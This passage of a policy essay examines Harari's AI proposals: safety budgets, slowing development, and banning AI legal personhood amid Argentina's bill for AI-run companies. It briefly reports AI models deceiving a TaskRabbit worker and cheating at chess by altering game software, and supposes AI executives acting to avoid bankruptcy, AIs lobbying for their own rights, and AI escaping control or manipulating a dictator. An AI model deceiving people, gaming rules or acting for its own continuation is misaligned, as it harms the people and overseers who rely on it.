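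Pierre Lemieux, writing for Econlib, is more worried about the state. He calls it a tragic illusion that governments would protect people from robots, and expects governments to use the robots against disobedient citizens. He would rather leave AI free and widely shared. Raskin thinks that is also dangerous, because AI could then teach anyone to make biological weapons. Lemieux is right that a safety regulator would not restrain a government's own use of AI. Harari fears totalitarian regimes at least as much as Lemieux does, but has proposed little that would restrain that use. The objection applies less to company liability, because private claimants can enforce it in independent courts.

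### The share of spending for safety

Harari also told the Geneva summit in 2023 that AI developers should have to invest a minimum amount in safety. Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust*, reported the idea without a figure. In 2024, Raskin cited an estimate by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that the world spends a thousand times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and proposed a ratio of about four to one instead. He based this on a loose analogy with the body, which spends 15 to 20% of its energy on the immune system, and with a city like Los Angeles, which spends about a quarter of its budget on services such as police and firefighters.

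*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Harari co-wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, urges large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, published in Science in May 2024, estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

| Rule | Safety share of a $10 billion research budget | Left for other research |
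|---|---|---|
| Russell's estimate of current spending (1,000 to 1) | About $10 million | About $9.99 billion |
| Raskin's ratio (4 to 1) | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (one third) | $3.33 billion | $6.67 billion |

What companies may count as safety spending matters more than the difference between the two proposals. Training a chatbot on human feedback makes it less likely to give dangerous advice, but also makes it more pleasant to use. Security that stops spies from stealing a model protects the public as well as the company's profits. If a company already spent $1.5 billion on human feedback and $500 million on security, it could meet Raskin's ratio by relabelling both as safety spending, without doing any new safety work.

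Bengio and colleagues list the problems that the money should address, such as understanding how models reach their answers, detecting dangerous abilities, and overseeing systems whose work people cannot easily check. An auditor could ask whether a project would still exist if it brought no commercial benefit, though this test would exclude some useful work. Spending is also a poor measure of safety, since a company could spend a third of its budget on safety and still fail to make its systems safe. A minimum share makes more sense as a supplement to testing, with the advantage that its cost grows with the size of the company.

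### Slowing deployment or development

In July 2023, Harari told an audience in Geneva that it was crucial to slow the deployment of AI, not its development. He thought an arms-race mentality made development very hard to stop. According to The Sociable, he compared AI to a dangerous virus, which is acceptable in a laboratory as long as nobody releases it, and he thought an AI system was also less dangerous in a laboratory.

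His other statements mostly go further. The pause letter he signed in March 2023 applied to training, which is part of development. By October 2024 he was calling the letter "a PR trick" that nobody had expected to work, although Raskin credited it with getting people to talk about the risks. The 2024 paper in Science recommends that governments be ready to license the development of the most powerful systems, and to halt it if the systems show worrying abilities. In Tokyo in 2025, Harari said that society needed to slow the pace of development.

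Harari then signed two international appeals. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI may cross. In a comment published by the same group, he warned that with AI, people may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes. A month later, in October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and wanted companies to build controllable AI that helps people now.

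He took the same position in London in October 2026. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked whether AI development should stop or pause, he said he was obviously not advocating that, because AI could do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. The Nerve quotes him calling the race to superintelligence "ideological, almost religious".

This is hard to reconcile with the virus comparison, but it fits his other proposals if each addresses a different danger. A counterfeit human harms nobody until it talks to the public, so controlling deployment is enough to prevent that harm. Keeping a system in the laboratory gives much less protection against people losing control of a system cleverer than themselves, because it might escape, a spy might steal it, or its makers might come to rely on it for their own decisions. Harari's favourite example suggests this weakness, since GPT-4 misled the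 TaskRabbit worker during tests before its release.

Harari has not proposed a specific limit at which development towards superintelligence would have to stop. Companies improve their models in steps, and a model that is better at designing drugs may also be better at designing its successor. A regulator could probably recognise superintelligence only once somebody had built it, so an enforceable rule would have to set the limit earlier, at a measured ability or an amount of computing power.

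### The race objection

Opponents of any slowdown argue that rivals will not stop. Harari says he has heard this from the companies themselves. By his account, most of their leaders agree after an hour or two of discussion that slowing down would be good, but each believes that their own company is the good guys and that its competitors would carry on.

He finds this contradictory, because people who say they cannot trust other humans also expect to find a way to trust a superintelligent AI, which nobody has any experience with. He concludes that they are working on the wrong problem and should build trust between humans first. In his August 2026 interview with The Economist, he mocked Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, for asking, in effect, what he could possibly do about it.

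How well this answer works depends on what the companies want. Suppose two laboratories each value a joint slowdown at 4, a race between them at 2, racing alone at 3, and slowing down alone at 0. A laboratory that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Slowing down is better whenever *p* is above two thirds, so more trust could end the race. But if racing alone is worth 5, because the winner would dominate the market or the world, racing is better at every value of *p*. Then only penalties or a different view of what winning is worth would help. Raskin tries to change that view when he says that the fear of everyone losing must become greater than the fear of losing to a rival.

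Harari argues that governments might come to fear losing control of AI because dictators worry most about powerful subordinates they cannot control. An AI could take over a dictatorship by manipulating a single paranoid man. So even hostile states have an interest in sharing research on keeping AI under human control.

Harari told Raskin that a treaty against autonomous weapons would be almost impossible to enforce, because no country could be sure what its rivals were building in secret. He preferred a treaty in which states pay for a shared institution to study AI, since anyone can check whether they have paid. His objection to a weapons treaty also applies to a ban on superintelligence, though less strongly while training the largest models still takes enormous data centres. Raskin expected the next major training runs to use about six gigawatts, roughly as much as Oregon or Washington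 State uses, which would be difficult to hide.

### How far governments and companies had moved by December 2026

Much of what Harari wanted in 2023 now has the support of the companies he wanted to regulate. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This implements September's voluntary White House accord, so it falls well short of a regulator that can refuse approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The last two measures would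 slow development, which Harari thought very difficult in 2023. Amodei opposes a general pause, as Harari now does. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

International cooperation has advanced less. In July 2026 the UN opened a two-day Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva for governments, companies, academics and civil society (Kawamori 2026, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). It is a forum for discussion and does not negotiate treaties. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails"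 but gave no details. China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Harari identified human control of AI as a common interest, but neither government has said what it would give up to protect it.

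## Denying AI legal personhood

In 2026 Harari began campaigning against recognizing AI systems as legal persons. Company liability ultimately works through people, who lose money, jobs or occasionally their freedom when their company breaks the law. Legal personhood for AI could leave no people to bear those losses.

In his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Harari asked the leaders in his audience whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons and, if not, how they were going to stop it, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Some reports say he demanded a global ban on AI personhood and others say he favoured AI personhood, but the transcript supports neither.

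He told them that AIs are obviously not persons, since they have neither a body nor a mind, but that the law does not require either for legal personhood. Corporations are legal persons in many countries, and so are rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. Until now their personhood was only a legal fiction, because human executives or trustees made the decisions. An AI could soon manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a corporation without a human deciding for it.

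Harari also argued that a country could not settle the matter alone. The United States might recognise millions of AIs as persons, which could then found companies and sell financial products too complicated to regulate. Other countries would have to either keep these AIs out and cut themselves off from the American financial system, or let them in and live with AI persons, whatever their own laws said.

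Harari called for a ban on AI legal personhood in a separate conversation with Max Tegmark in Davos. Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* sums up his opinion there as "Just don't." In the spring, his company, Sapienship, published the brief *AI Agents Are Here: Leaders Need a Plan*. HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, a video that recommends the brief, quotes Harari's description of millions of AI agents buying property, donating to politicians and filing lawsuits without human supervision. He concludes that "AI should not be granted legal personhood" and that the decision cannot wait.

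### Milei's non-human corporations

Harari later wrote that he had expected governments to consider the idea some day, but had never imagined it would happen four months after Davos. On 29 May 2026 the government of Argentine president Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to rewrite the country's company law. Milei promoted the bill in the Financial Times on 3 June, proposing a legal category for non-human corporations, which AI agents or robots would operate. Human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", as quoted by AI Directory.

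Milei expects this to create enormous wealth. He compared it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credits with introducing limited liability, the rule that investors can lose no more than they put in. According to Buenos Aires Times (2026), he believes that limited liability led to the Industrial Revolution, and that AI will now free people from the limits of the human brain as machines freed them from the limits of muscle. His other reason is legal certainty. The rules for investors in automated businesses are now unclear, and with a defined category, investors and anyone who deals with them would know which rules apply.

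The bill is more cautious than the article. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, says a company could do business entirely through AI agents, without employees, if it put "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a type of company that runs on smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) notes that even this type would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a compliance officer wherever rules against money laundering apply. A director who configures or supervises an AI would remain answerable for what it does. These provisions give an injured person somebody to pursue, although the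 promoter's guarantee may help little if the company causes harm years after its formation.

The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June. He saw no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived it in committee on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Specialists were still giving senators conflicting advice on 19 August (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026).

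### What an AI has to lose

Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times on 8 June. He praised the president's determination to improve Argentina's economy but called legal personhood "a master key" (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026). Legal personhood lets a company own assets, but it also lets the company sue and, in some countries, fund election campaigns. A government that granted it to AI only to attract investment would therefore also be letting AI into its courts and politics.

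He then argued that nobody would know how to punish such a company. In the extracts published in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa*, he says that human chief executives fear bankruptcy as officers of a company, but as living beings they fear ten years in prison even more. Prison would mean nothing to an AI chief executive, which is not a living being, but bankruptcy would end its existence, so it would presumably do anything to avoid going bankrupt.

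As evidence, Harari cited tests by Palisade Research in which some advanced models that were losing at chess tried to cheat by manipulating the game's software. The tests show that a model may break rules to win, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if it could lose something by cheating.

Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He thought Harari had contradicted himself. Milei argued that if an AI fears bankruptcy as a human fears death, it has more at stake than an executive facing prison, so he would expect it to stay well within the law. He added that humans look for loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the fraud at the American energy firm Enron.

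Both men can be right, depending on how much the company still owns. Suppose a fraud would bring in $50,000, with a one in three chance that the authorities discover it and confiscate everything the company has, including the proceeds. If the company has assets of *A* before the fraud, its expected gain is two thirds of $50,000 minus one third of *A*.

| The company's assets | Expected result of the fraud |
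|---|---|
| $200,000 | A loss of about $33,300 |
| $100,000 | Neither gain nor loss |
| $20,000 | A gain of about $26,700 |
| Nothing | A gain of about $33,300 |

A rich company has good reason to behave, as Milei says, but Harari is right that this reason almost disappears when the company is close to bankruptcy. Human directors of a failing company feel the same temptation, but they can still go to prison after the money has gone. Harari is therefore right that an AI company would lack a deterrent. A legislature could partly replace it by requiring AI companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

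Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply the argument about assets to AI systems themselves, as summarised by Alexander and Caviola (2026). They argue that an advanced agent would have goals and would need money or computing power to pursue them. If it could own property and sign contracts, a court could fine it or cut off its access to computers, which would give it a reason to obey the law. It would not have to be conscious for this to work, any more than a corporation does. Salib and Goldstein also think that an AI able to trade with people would have less reason to take what it wants by force.

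Their argument has some force, because an AI that owns nothing is in the position of the company in the table's last row. But it depends on the AI responding to incentives roughly as people do, and on courts staying strong enough to take its property away. Alexander and Caviola think the overall effect on AI behaviour is still unclear.

### Who pays for the harm

Milei's best argument is about the victims. He says that if AI companies are riskier than others, it becomes more important to know which assets belong to them, and that he would rather have a claim against an AI's property than no protection at all. But the companies that make or operate an AI system can already be liable for the harm it does, and they usually have more money than the system would.

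Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute shares Harari's fear that legal personhood for AI would let the companies behind it escape liability. In *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), he argues that a firm could use an AI entity to take risks it would not take in its own name, then let the entity fail when something went wrong. A parent company with $200 million might leave the AI company with $20,000, which would limit what victims could recover and keep the AI company's assets low enough for fraud to be profitable. The programmer Maximiliano Firtman reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite view of AI. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) summarizes his argument that AI agents have no free will, so companies of this kind would only help to hide the humans behind them.

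Defenders of personhood answer that the existing rules may fail with more advanced agents. If an AI commits a crime that nobody intended or could have foreseen, a claimant may be unable to prove that any person or company was at fault. Strict liability would solve much of this problem without making the AI a person. Alexander and Caviola accept that strict liability might be enough for today's language models, and doubt that those models should have legal personhood.

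The newsletter Future of Citizenship criticizes Harari for rejecting personhood without offering an alternative. It cites the medieval deodand, under which a bale of hay that fell on someone's head could be guilty, and describes AI as a bale of hay that really does act on its own. Harari does propose an alternative, which is to hold companies liable, but he has mostly applied it to what algorithms recommend. He would have to extend it to what AI agents buy, sign and sell.

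### The Dutch East India Company

Harari ended his article with the company that Milei had chosen as a model. In 1619 it captured the port of Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, burned it down and built Batavia in its place. Batavia became the capital of an Asian empire that the company ruled for its shareholders' benefit. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) also mentions the massacre on the Banda Islands, whose people had resisted the company's demand for exclusive trade. Historians call the company a "company-state". Harari warned that Argentina might become an "AI-state", whose people would find it even harder to rebel.

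Humans ran the Dutch East India Company, and they feared prison and death as much as anyone, so the example cannot show that a company becomes more dangerous without humans in charge. If anything, it weakens Harari's argument about prison, because the threat of punishment does little to deter people when no court will prosecute.

Milei objected that the Dutch state had given the company sovereign powers, including the right to administer territory, use military force and conclude treaties. This is correct, and no Argentine company would have such powers under his bill. But his objection also implies that a company's conduct depends heavily on the powers governments grant it, which is why Harari worries about a master key. Milei says AI companies would be under the rule of law in exactly the same way as conventional ones, which is hard to reconcile with his promise to keep AI itself unregulated.

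The comparison works better as a warning about supervision. Letters between Amsterdam and Batavia took many months, so the directors often learned what their officers had done long after they could have prevented it. The difficulty with AI would be speed, since a board that meets once a month cannot supervise a manager that signs thousands of contracts an hour.

### Thin and thick personhood

Brakel distinguishes thin personhood from thick. Thin personhood covers owning property, making contracts and going to court, and a river in New Zealand has it. Adult citizens have thick personhood, which also includes political rights such as the vote. The line between the two is blurred in practice. American law gives corporations free speech rights, and Harari pointed out in Davos that Alphabet, Google's parent company, can donate to a presidential campaign.

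Thick personhood would be dangerous mainly because AIs can be copied. In a city with 600,000 voters, a company that registered a million copies of its model overnight could decide every election. A right to free speech would also cause problems, since AI persons could flood public debate at almost no cost. Brakel expects that they would also challenge labeling rules for their content in court, and that they might sometimes win. Such a lawsuit could overturn Harari's disclosure rule.

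Alexander and Caviola take these dangers seriously but would address them with specific prohibitions, such as bans on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. That would leave room for a narrow legal status meant only to impose duties.

Specific prohibitions would deal with voting well enough, but copying also complicates thin personhood. Milei expects AI to make starting a business easier, so that many small firms replace a few dominant ones. He worries more about states, because only they hold a monopoly of power. But 10,000 firms run by copies of one model might all make the same decision on the same day. Competition authorities could easily miss that because they look at how many firms share a market.

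### Exclusion laws in the United States

Four American states already have laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before Harari had proposed any of the measures described here, so he did not start the movement. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, both well before his speech in Davos, and Tennessee is the fourth. Legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states altogether.

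The motives for denying AI legal personhood have changed over time. The Idaho law denies personhood to environmental features, animals and inanimate objects as well as AI, and the debate over it was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Several sponsors of later bills give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, cites the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God, and predicts that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". Other sponsors want to keep humans accountable or to protect children from chatbots.

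The laws change little for now, since AI systems already had no legal rights in these states. They mainly constrain judges, who can develop American law case by case and might otherwise have recognised an AI as a person one day.

The four state laws deny personhood to AI but do not address whether an AI may run a corporation, and Alexander and Caviola think somebody could try to set up a corporation run that way. Milei's bill would make such a company a legal person without giving separate status to the AI that runs it. The law that Harari asked for on Klein's podcast, stating that AIs are not persons, would leave the same gap. To prevent companies without humans, a legislature would need to require at least one human director with real power to overrule the AI.

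Voters seem to agree with Harari. In June 2026, the Voters' Voice Poll, by Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights, found that 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to be treated as a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll does not show what these voters would think of a company like Milei's, since someone could regard AI as a tool and still let a company use it for every decision.

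### Possible consciousness and the case for waiting

Some people support AI rights for the sake of the AIs. Researchers such as Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think AI systems might be or become conscious, and conscious systems might be able to suffer. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, argues that legal rights improved the lives of groups of humans who had lacked them, and expects the same for other sentient beings. If this is right, a law denying AIs personhood could leave many sentient AIs without legal standing to complain of cruelty.

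Alexander and Caviola object most strongly to the recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that declare that AI is not sentient. Scientists disagree about whether AI can be conscious, and a legislature's vote will not change the answer. They consider even the simpler bans premature, because nobody yet knows which rights would make AI safer, and because laws are hard to undo.

A legislature could protect AIs from suffering without granting them legal personhood, just as many countries forbid cruelty to animals without letting animals own property. Harari's case against personhood does not depend on AIs having no feelings, because a conscious AI could still manage a company that no prison sentence would deter. A law denying AIs personhood is therefore easier to defend if it does not mention consciousness, and Idaho's law does not.

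In his August 2026 interview with The Economist, Harari urged people to resist AI rights now because he fears that AIs will sway the debate over their own rights. 0dev's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns Against Granting Rights to AI* also reports this fear. If he is right, waiting would leave later generations to decide the question while AIs took part in the debate.

Harari disagrees with Alexander and Caviola less than it appears, since neither side wants to make today's chatbots legal persons. They differ over which mistake would be harder to correct. Harari seems to be right on this point, because a legislature can repeal an exclusion law if the evidence changes, whereas an AI that already owned property could spend it on keeping its rights. His argument about persuasion proves less. A system that felt nothing could plead for rights as movingly as one that suffered, which is a good reason to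 disregard such pleas, but evidence that did not rely on the AI's own words would still deserve consideration.
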